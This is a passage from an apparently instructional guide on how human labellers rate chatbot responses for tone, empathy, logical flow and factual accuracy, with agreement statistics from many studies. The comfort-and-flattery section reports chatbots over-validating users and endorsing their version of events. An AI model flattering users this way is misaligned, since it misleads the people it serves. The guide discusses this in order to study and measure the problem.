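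The company can decide how formal its chatbot's **register** should be, but it needs to find out from readers whether they understand phrases such as "concomitant use of NSAIDs and anticoagulants". Labellers with university degrees may overestimate how many people do, so comprehension tests should include people with less education.

**Flow** can be divided in a similar way. Careful readers can usually tell whether a conclusion follows from the steps before it, so a majority vote among them is reasonable. Whether B's warning should come before the list of symptoms depends on what a worried reader needs first, so the developer should ask people like the intended reader and record how their answers divide.

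None of the five criteria clearly requires labellers to have authority. Coyne reserves it for questions on which he thinks the public should have a say, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. To have that authority, labellers would need to be a random or representative sample, and the company would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. An ordinary labelling pool doesn't qualify. For example, of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

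Instructions can change whether labellers report their own reactions or apply set criteria. In an experiment on hate speech, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) compared people asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful with people asked to apply detailed criteria. Agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.20 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. It was 0.15 in a control group given little instruction, so the detailed guidelines probably account for most of the difference. Such guidelines suit a company enforcing a house style, but not one trying to learn how people react to a condolence message.

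Many instructions leave unclear whose standards labellers should apply. Coyne criticises the InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" because labellers cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Some of their disagreement may come from applying different standards. The same confusion can affect how ratings are filtered. Wang and colleagues filtered out large disagreements, which they said could mean that the task was too subjective or that labellers had missed something important. Another check could correct an oversight, but not the subjectivity of the task.

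### Separate ratings or one verdict?

Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate criteria, each with its own labellers, instructions and method of combining answers. If InstructGPT's labellers had scored truthfulness and helpfulness separately during training, the researchers could have changed the priority afterwards and recalculated the winners. With only the preferred response recorded, they would have needed new judgements. Mercor advises companies to record which version of the instructions applied to each task, partly so that they don't penalise labellers for following an old rule. A version number shows that the priority changed, but not what a labeller would have chosen under the new priority.

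The opposing argument is that the criteria are not really separate. "The good news is that ibuprofen is fine" is both warm and false. Someone who rates only affect may give it a 5, although reassurance is the wrong response to a real danger. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues more generally for judging the whole case. It compares each choice in preference labelling to legal interpretation, because broad principles do not specify in advance which should prevail in a borderline case. The daughter will also receive the answer as a whole. InstructGPT's labellers had a sensible test for borderline cases, which was to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

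Separate ratings still have to be combined into one decision. Coyne admits that his proposal leaves open how much each criterion should count. He argues that a single reward also contains weights, though hidden ones, and that developers can ask whether the weighting should follow the designers' preferences, evidence or public authority. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an overall verdict avoids the problem, but it leaves the weights undecided. Separate pipelines also require more computing and more of labellers' time. Coyne cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ones, and a later section covers how developers train on separate ratings.

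The case for judging criteria separately is strongest for facts, because a labeller can check them against a source without deciding how much kindness should count. It is weaker for tone and affect, which are hard to judge apart from each other or from what the response says. A reasonable compromise would be for one person to check the claims and pass the results to another, who then judges the whole response. If the second labeller knew that A's advice could cause a serious bleed, they would be much less likely to choose A for its warmth. The developer would still have to decide how large an error must be for a kind answer to lose, and should write that limit into the guidelines.

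## How do labellers judge tone, affect and register?

Tone, affect and register overlap in most real answers, but short sentences can show them separately. Suppose a user writes, "I missed the deadline for my tax return and I'm panicking. What happens now?" The invented replies below all give the same information.

| Reply | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "You missed the deadline, so you will have to pay a fine." | Nothing (this is the plain version) |
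| "You should have filed on time. Now you will have to pay a fine." | Tone: the reply blames the reader |
| "I can see why you're panicking. You missed the deadline, so you will have to pay a fine." | Affect: the reply responds to the reader's fear |
| "As you did not submit your return by the deadline, you will incur a financial penalty." | Register: the wording is official |

The criteria overlap, since the sympathetic reply also sounds kinder and some labellers would raise its score for tone as well. But they can also diverge. "Please accept our sincere condolences" is sympathetic and formal, while "Cheer up, you'll laugh about this next week!" is friendly and casual but dismisses the panic.

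When a reply sounds wrong, a labeller can ask which edit would fix it. If the edit would remove a reproach or a boast, the problem is tone. If it would acknowledge the user's feelings or remove cheerfulness about bad news, the problem is affect. If it would make the wording plainer or more formal, the problem is register.

### Cues and context

The main cues for tone are how a text addresses the reader, how much it hedges and how intense its wording is. In the ibuprofen example, response A addresses the daughter as "you", while B refers to "patients". Hedges such as "may" can be tactful or evasive. B's "Paracetamol may constitute an alternative, subject to individual suitability" protects the writer more than it helps the daughter. Exclamation marks and words like "absolutely" suit a holiday plan better than a drug warning.

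For affect, the labeller checks whether the response acknowledges the feeling the user expressed. A's "that sounds like a miserable night for you both" does this well because it refers to her situation. A stock phrase such as "I understand your frustration" would be worse, since she is frightened rather than frustrated. The emotion also has to suit the facts, and A's "good news" does not.

Vocabulary, contractions and layout are cues for register. Headings and bullet points help a reader compare mortgages, but they make a condolence note seem businesslike.

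All these cues depend on context. The phrase "concomitant use of NSAIDs and anticoagulants" would be fine in an answer to a pharmacist, and a joke may be welcome if the user joked first. Labellers therefore need to see the user's message and often the conversation before it. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages. A labeller who sees only the last exchange might reward a breezy answer that is inappropriate given the earlier messages.

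### How consistently do people judge formality?

*An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (Pavlick and Tetreault, 2016) examined how formal a sentence sounds, which is a simpler question than whether its register fits. Five people rated each of about 11,000 sentences from news, blogs, professional emails and the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, on a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). The instructions described formal language only briefly and encouraged people to follow their instincts.

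To measure agreement, Pavlick and Tetreault repeatedly picked one person's rating at random and compared it with the rounded average of the other four. Weighted kappa was 0.59 for emails, 0.54 for Yahoo Answers, 0.31 for blogs and 0.17 for news. Two individual labellers would probably agree less than this, because an average of four ratings varies less than a single rating.

The kappa for news may be low because the sentences were similar in formality, rather than because people judge news badly. Formality varied least in news, followed by blogs, Yahoo Answers and emails, and kappa rose in the same order. When most sentences are fairly formal, even small disagreements are large compared with the real differences between sentences, so kappa falls. The same could happen when labellers compare answers from a single chatbot with a consistent style.

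An average rating can also hide disagreement. Everyone rated a sentence recommending peppermint tea close to 0, because it was neither formal nor informal. A sentence that began "Governor, if this was intentionally done" and ended by telling the culprit to "go to hell" got ratings from −3 to 3. Its average was also near the middle, at −0.6, but only because it mixed two registers. A chatbot answer that opens like a legal letter and ends with "no worries!" could split labellers in the same way.

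Pavlick and Tetreault also asked people to make 1,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers more formal, then examined 100 of the rewrites. Half changed the capitalisation and 39% changed the punctuation. A third paraphrased something, such as changing "awesome" to "very nice". Contractions were expanded in 16%, and 16% added context that readers would otherwise have had to infer. Chatbots seldom make capitalisation mistakes, so people who rate them have to rely more on less obvious cues.

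The ratings don't measure whether the formality suited the reader, and people's standards seem to shift with the genre. The news sentence "He bought and bought and never stopped" scored −2.2, close to the −3 for a Yahoo answer that began with "LOL" and ended in capitals and three exclamation marks. To judge register, labellers need to know where the text will appear and who will read it.

### How consistently do people judge empathy?

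Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings from three experts, crowd workers and AI models. They used 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal problem and a human supporter replied. The conversations came in equal numbers from four datasets, each with its own framework, or set of questions:

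- **Empathetic Dialogues** has three questions, of which only one concerns empathy.
- **EPITOME** also has three, on whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the person's experience and communicates an understanding of it.
- **Perceived Empathy** has nine, including how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated and cared for.
- **Lend an Ear** has six, which also cover faults such as giving unsolicited advice or turning the conversation to oneself.

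The table gives weighted kappas for some of the 21 questions. The expert column shows the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the crowd and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median rating.

| Question | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it explore the person's experience? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
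| Would it make the person feel validated? | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Experts agreed most when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to infer what the supporter had understood. Matching the median of three ratings is easier than matching one person, so Gemini's median of 0.60 doesn't mean it judged better than the experts. Gemini was also bad at recognising dismissive replies, which the 0.60 doesn't reflect.

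Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers rewarded good intentions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

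The crowd matched the experts well on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) later found that participants reliably recognised replies as more empathic when the replies met the usual criteria for empathic communication. So people without training can recognise empathy, although they are much less reliable on some finer questions.

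Some of those finer questions may not be worth asking separately. On eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's rating could largely be predicted from the ratings on the other questions. Scoring "understood", "affirmed" and "seen" separately would mostly count the same quality three times.

The experts' agreement is also limited as evidence, because they may have shared assumptions that other experts would dispute. All three co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare the ratings with those of the people who had received the replies. The crowd's median agreement with the recipients was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. Recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously, which would make their judgements look more alike than they were. Still, the experts' greater agreement with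 each other doesn't show that they were better at predicting how a reply made someone feel.

### Comfort and flattery

A warm reply can do harm by agreeing too readily. If a user says that her sister hasn't phoned for a month and must hate her, "It hurts not to hear from her" acknowledges the feeling. "She obviously doesn't care about you" also sounds supportive, but it endorses a guess about the sister. Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, calls such agreement over-validation in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). One of his examples is a model telling a user, "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you".

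Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, rated comfort and agreement separately. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They rated the answers for what they call soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what caused it or who was to blame).

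Both roles made the answers more soothing. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Yet 94 American adults without clinical training rated the two roles about equally helpful in a sample of 90 answers, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

These lay raters also had trouble recognising endorsement when the questionnaire asked about it directly. Chi and colleagues measured the lay raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the texts. The ICC was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. Two clinically trained raters had weighted kappas, which are roughly comparable to ICCs, of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on the same behaviours. When both trained raters marked a type of endorsement as present, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in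 only 18 of 30 cases.

With only thirty cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also agreed only modestly with each other on endorsement. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear it. But it was almost unrelated to soothing across nearly 9,000 answers, which is a good reason to rate the two separately. Labellers told to reward "validation" have to guess whether it means accepting the user's feelings or the user's version of events. A later section discusses whether models learn to flatter from such ratings.

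### When clinicians disagree

Clinical training doesn't guarantee agreement either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some of whom wrote ideal responses and some of whom rated the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious difficulty, including psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

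OpenAI doesn't correct these figures for chance agreement. If the clinicians found half the responses desirable, the figures would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, and its sample answers show how to comfort a user without endorsing what he believes. One invented user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is scared and under stress, but tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this.

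Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight criteria. They had a rubric describing each point on the scale and a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences. Even so, the ICC was only 0.20 for empathy and validation, and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria. For empathy, two psychiatrists' average scores were more than a point apart on a five-point scale.

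Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response might make the user close the chat and never seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context and was the strictest. Expert B's empathy scores also closely tracked B's scores for an apparently separate criterion, whether the response was clear about the limits of AI. B may have been recording an overall impression for both criteria.

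Agreement was much better among Kumar's experts, which may be because the materials were different. Kumar and colleagues used replies written by people, and for three of the four datasets they deliberately included some with very high and very low crowd ratings. Jafari and colleagues used responses from four recent chatbots, which were probably more alike. As with the news sentences, this similarity would reduce measured agreement even if the judges were equally careful. Jafari's empathy criterion also combined warmth, compassion and the absence of stigma in one score.

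Jafari and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical values, which averaging can't resolve. This convincingly describes the experts' priorities, but a better rubric could still have reduced the disagreement in their scores. On the limits of AI, where agreement was lowest, Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2. C gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

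The rubric could have included two factual questions instead, one about the reminder and one about the suggestion of help. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the answers. The developer would then have to decide whether to require the reminder, a policy question that can't be settled by averaging A's and C's scores.

### What can better instructions fix?

Vague wording is the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. Instead of asking "Is the tone appropriate?", a project could ask whether the response blames the user, names the feeling the user expressed and uses only words that a reader without medical training would know. Labellers may also need practice with examples, because Chi's lay raters missed much of the endorsement even with a version of the rubric adapted for them.

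**Culture and dialect** cause disagreements that instructions can reduce but not eliminate. "He's in a better place" may console a religious family but offend an atheist. "Kindly do the needful" is a normal polite request in Indian business English but sounds odd to many British readers. Labellers can also misread the user. A labeller who doesn't know Irish English may think "I'm after missing the deadline" means that the user wants to miss it, when it means that she has just missed it.

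Guidelines can specify the intended audience but can't give labellers a lifetime's knowledge of it, so the project has to send each task to people who already have that knowledge. To test whether a shared background matters, a developer could copy the design of *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). For each social media post, three labellers shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three others differed on at least two of these. All six labelled the emotions they saw in the post, and the researchers compared their labels with those of the post's author.

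Labellers who understand the question and know the audience can still disagree because of **taste**. One may find exclamation marks friendly while another finds them childish. A house style that allows at most one per answer will raise agreement, as happened in the hate speech experiment, but it won't change how much each labeller likes them. Some labellers may also have no settled preference, which a later section discusses.

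Labellers can imagine another person's distress but don't feel it, and instructions can do little about this. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people took part in customer service conversations and reported their own emotions, and outside labellers then labelled the same conversations. Agreement between the two, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.21. Some participants reported annoyance where the labeller saw no emotion.

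By the fiftieth condolence note, a paid labeller may see "I'm so sorry for your loss" as a cliché, although a bereaved reader will probably see it only once that day. The labeller also knows that the death is somebody else's, and perhaps invented. Asking labellers to "put yourself in the user's position" may make them more attentive, but they will still be guessing how a bereaved reader would feel.

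### Is there a correct answer?

People can agree about many elements of tone. Kumar's experts agreed on whether a reply gave advice or explored the person's experience. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 when rating comfort and support in 15-minute conversations. Coyne's view that a chatbot's tone has no correct answer is persuasive when the choice is between sounding excited and sounding neutral.

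Narrow questions can be difficult too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested AI judges on seven criteria for answering people with signs of psychosis, such as whether the response validates a delusion. The judges' kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, and from 0.34 to 1.00 (perfect agreement) on individual criteria.

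In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), another AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the same conversations five times with almost identical results (reliability 0.98). But it disagreed with clinicians most often by rating what they considered best practice as having a high potential for harm.

The evidence that labellers agree is therefore much stronger for what a response does than for whether it does the right thing. Trained labellers should be able to agree that response A ends by praising the daughter with "You're taking good care of her", but would probably find it much harder to agree on whether she would welcome the praise.

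## How do labellers judge logical flow?

"Logical flow" can mean that the sentences connect, that their order helps the reader, or that the conclusion follows from the reasons given. If a guideline has only a single "flow" score, labellers have to decide for themselves which of these they are scoring. In the ibuprofen example, response B is weak on connection because it jumps from vomiting blood to paracetamol with no explanation of how they are related, and weak on order because it puts the warning last.

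These faults can occur separately, as two invented answers show. A user asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow:

"Too much water starves a plant's roots of oxygen, and its leaves then turn yellow. Your plant's leaves have turned yellow. It is therefore getting too much water, so don't water it for the next two weeks."

The advice reads smoothly, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because drought and poor light can also turn leaves yellow. If the soil is already dry, following the advice could kill the plant.

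Another user asks when to leave home for a 9:40 train:

"The walk takes you 25 minutes, so count back from 9:38. Leave by 9:13. The doors close two minutes before departure. Your train departs at 9:40."

Here the conclusion follows, but the reader sees 9:38 before learning where it comes from. It would be better to start with "Leave by 9:13" and then explain the departure time, the doors and the walk.

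### Tracing the steps

To catch such faults, a labeller can outline the response and note what each step depends on. The outline of the houseplant answer would look like this:

| Step | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Too much water turns leaves yellow | General knowledge |
| 2. This plant's leaves are yellow | The user's message |
| 3. This plant is getting too much water | Steps 1 and 2, and an unstated premise that nothing else is the cause |
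| 4. Don't water it for two weeks | Step 3 |

For each step, the labeller asks whether it could be false even if everything it depends on were true. Step 3 could be, so a premise is missing. In the train answer, the outline shows that the first sentence depends on the last two. Many good answers open with their conclusion, but this one opens with 9:38, which is only an intermediate result.

The labeller also looks for contradictions by comparing each claim with the others and with the user's message. For example, a Lisbon itinerary might list a museum as closed on Mondays and then include a Monday visit to it three paragraphs later.

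A mistake in one step can make a later step wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tested AI models on altered puzzles, instructed evaluators to mark a "cascading error" only when a step's premise came directly from an earlier faulty conclusion. In the houseplant answer, step 4 is a cascading error caused by the mistake in step 3.

Outlining also helps labellers separate bad logic from bad facts. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built software that finds the premises of each step in a model's reasoning, checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows. In their example, a model dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how many years have passed. The launch was actually in 1990, but the subtraction follows from the date the model gave. A labeller should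 therefore mark the error under facts but not under logic.

### One score or many marks?

Older studies of coherence often asked raters for a single score. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers and three experts rate AI summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The coherence score covered both whether a summary was well organised and whether it built from sentence to sentence.

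Across all four criteria, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then rechecked their largest disagreements, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores during the recheck, so some of the increase may be due to conformity. Afterwards, they still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts had at first, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores. The experts gave one clear summary 5.0 for coherence and another, with confusing pronouns, 2.7, while the crowd workers gave them 3.4 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowd workers had let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores.

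Labellers find it even harder to agree on a single score for longer texts. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked three crowd workers to rate the coherence of AI-written book summaries, which averaged about 35 sentences, and alpha was only 0.19. They then had workers read a few sentences at a time, highlight each error and name its type, such as a contradiction or a character who appears without introduction. Alpha for whether a passage contained any coherence error was 0.69 for the crowd and 0.90 for three experts.

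The smaller passages were only one reason the workers agreed. The workers had also passed a qualification task and received individual feedback, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to agree on than a score out of five. They agreed much less on which words were at fault. Measured word by word, their alpha was 0.69 for characters without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt changes of scene and 0.13 for contradictions. Even the experts reached only 0.18 on contradictions, partly because they highlighted different stretches of text for the same fault.

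Most of the errors that workers marked were real, but each worker missed many that others found. In one summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd made it hard for him to find work, and only one of the three workers noticed that the reason was missing. Goyal and colleagues therefore combined all three workers' marks.

They also found that overall coherence scores correlated slightly more strongly with language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition (−0.34), than with coherence errors (−0.26). A labeller who gives one score may therefore mark a text down more for a clumsy sentence than for a gap in the story.

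The models in both studies are obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The advantage of marking specific passages should last longer, because it depends on how people read.

### Step-by-step labels

In mathematics, labellers can mark each step of an argument. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 AI-written solutions. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. They therefore didn't have to judge steps built on a mistake, but they also left any later, unrelated mistakes unmarked.

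According to the paper's main text, labellers use the neutral label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. According to its summary of the labelling instructions, they use it for steps that are correct and easy to check but make no progress. A neutral label therefore doesn't show whether the labeller saw a problem.

Labellers had to match the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time on 30 gold items before joining the main phase. The researchers chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for that phase, and only 13% of its solutions reached the correct answer. Labellers also saw the correct answer to each problem, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. Someone rating the houseplant answer would not know in advance whether it contained a mistake.

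The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each score about 0.82, and a single doubtful step can lower the score sharply. On recent science and maths exam questions, this model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two models had different training sets, so the gap is not purely due to the labels, but step labels also did better in smaller controlled experiments.

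### Do people notice bad reasoning?

More recently, researchers have planted errors in AI explanations to see whether people find them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Workers flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those missing an important premise or step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so an omission raised the rate by only 24 percentage points.

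Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, and making moral judgements about pictures is not a typical chatbot task. Still, the flaw in the houseplant answer is a missing premise, and these results suggest that many labellers would overlook it.

Workers who missed an error also agreed more with the model's judgement (4.08 on a scale of 1 to 7) than those who noticed it (3.30). People may look less closely at an argument when they like its conclusion, or noticing the error may have changed their minds.

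A more specific question might help labellers notice omissions. When Park and colleagues gave AI judges a list of error types instead of a general question, the judges caught 79% of omissions, up from 31%, with no increase in false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. The researchers did not test these questions on people.

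Showing how the steps depend on each other seems to help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked four- to seven-step explanations of school maths problems. The error detection rate was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with a diagram that linked each value to the ones used to calculate it. People using the diagram were also slightly faster. This is decent support for outlining, although the software drew the diagram, and a labeller would need time to make one.

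Other kinds of structure can make reasoning harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people checked short explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct explanations. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format (26%) than plain steps (22%). The study was small, and the wording changed along with the format, but the results are a good reason not to assume that headings and plans make reasoning easier to check.

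Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer (alpha between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format). These explanations averaged about four steps, and longer reasoning is probably harder to check. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, several of whom struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or changed direction. A survey of nine people can't show how many errors people miss, but detection rates measured on short explanations are probably too high for long ones.

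Agreement also depends on what labellers have to decide. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), two people judged whether a model's reasoning was fully correct on retrieval tasks with known answers, and they agreed on 96% of 50 items (kappa 0.92). In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), labellers chose which of two explanations about a sound recording had the better reasoning, and they agreed only half the time (kappa −0.09).

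### Why can kappa be low when labellers agree?

The labellers in *Long Listening Thoughts* agreed 94% of the time on a simpler question, whether the reasoning was valid. Kappa was still only −0.03, because they judged nearly all of it valid and would have agreed about as often by chance. The same problem can affect coherence ratings of chatbots, which a later section compares with ratings on other criteria.

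Suppose two labellers pass or fail 100 answers for coherence. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each passes 4 that the other fails. They agree on 92% of answers, as in the first section's example, where kappa was 0.84. But here each labeller passes 94% of the answers, which raises chance agreement from 50% to 88.7% (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06).

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Chance alone would produce about 11 disagreements, and the labellers had 8, which is 29% fewer. In the first section's example, the labellers also had 8 disagreements, but chance would have produced 50, so they had 84% fewer.

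Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If both labellers had passed the two answers they both failed, they would still agree on 92% of answers, but kappa would drop to −0.04.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes both positions. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if every rating had been random. Kraemer and colleagues argue that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are very alike. In the invented case, the low kappa reflects a real weakness. Each labeller failed six answers, but they had only two of these in common, so the labellers are poor at identifying incoherent answers.

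Other measures show how much the two examples differ:

| Measure | First section's example | Nearly all coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass / both fail / split | 46 / 46 / 8 | 90 / 2 / 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on passes | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement on fails | 92% | 33% |

For two categories, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1 (*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, 2026). AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. That estimate is 11.3% here. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than correcting the same measure. Neither PABAK nor AC1 shows how poorly these labellers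 agree on failures.

Agreement on fails is twice the number of answers that both labellers failed, divided by the total number of fails they gave, which here is 4/12, or 33%. Alongside kappa, a project should report the counts in the table's first row, raw agreement, and separate agreement on passes and fails. It can also add answers with planted faults until failures are common. This makes kappa more stable and shows how many faults labellers catch, but the results apply to the altered set of answers, not to the labellers' everyday work.

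## How do labellers fact-check complex claims?

Labellers have to check the facts in a response as well as its logic, because sound reasoning from a false premise can give a wrong answer. They split the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that they can check separately, and choose which ones to check. They then search for evidence, weigh the sources and decide whether each claim is supported, contradicted or unresolved. They combine these verdicts into a rating.

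*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a nine-stage routine that professional fact-checkers follow, from monitoring public debate to correcting their published verdicts. Automated checkers only detect a claim, look for earlier checks of it, retrieve documents and assign a label. A labeller's work is closer to an automated checker's, because the labeller doesn't choose the text and publishes nothing.

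### A date, a quantity and a cause

Suppose a response contains this invented sentence: "In March 2022 Westhaven lowered its speed limit to 20 mph, which cut road injuries by 30%." A labeller could split it into four claims:

| Claim | What would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Westhaven lowered its speed limit to 20 mph | The council's order | Supported |
| The change happened in March 2022 | The start date in the order | Supported |
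| Road injuries fell by 30% | Police figures from before and after | Supported for 2021 to 2023 |
| The lower limit caused the fall | An estimate of injuries without the change | Unresolved |

The date is easy to check, although the labeller should make sure March is when the limit changed, not when the council voted for it.

The percentage depends on which years the labeller compares. If police recorded 120 injuries in 2021, 102 in 2022 and 84 in 2023, injuries fell 30% from 2021 to 2023 but only 15% from 2021 to 2022. The sentence gives no period, so the labeller should note which years make it true.

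The cause is much harder to establish. If injuries fell by 25% over the same two years in a neighbouring town that kept its 30 mph limit, Westhaven might have had about 90 injuries without the change. The new limit would then explain only six of the 36 fewer injuries, and even those could be due to chance.

The causal claim is hard to split because it is about how the other claims are connected. The limit and the injuries could both have fallen without one causing the other. A labeller can ask, for example, whether traffic also fell or whether the police changed how they record injuries. But the answers are evidence for or against the causal claim rather than parts of it, and there is always another possible explanation to rule out.

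The labeller looks for a study that has already made such a comparison. If the only source is a press release in which the council credits the new limit for the fall in injuries, the labeller can confirm only that the council made that claim. A good correction would state that injuries fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023, after the limit changed, without giving a cause.

### How finely should labellers split a text?

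According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore was the first method to check long texts by their atomic claims. To develop it, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system Perplexity write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic claims for each biography, and human workers corrected the lists, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%. Freelance fact-checkers then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant.

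The score for a biography is a simple proportion:

score = supported claims / all atomic claims

Irrelevant claims count in the total. A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%, though these versions are long out of date. In the study, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict on each sentence would have hidden the difference.

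The Westhaven sentence would score 75%, with three of its four claims supported. It would score 100% if the person splitting it dropped the causal claim, and 80% if they added the trivial claim that Westhaven had a speed limit before 2022. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that two ways of splitting the same text can produce different scores, and that the resulting claims can all be true but misrepresent the original. A labeller can guard against the second problem by rereading the original sentence and checking whether the list of claims leaves anything out.

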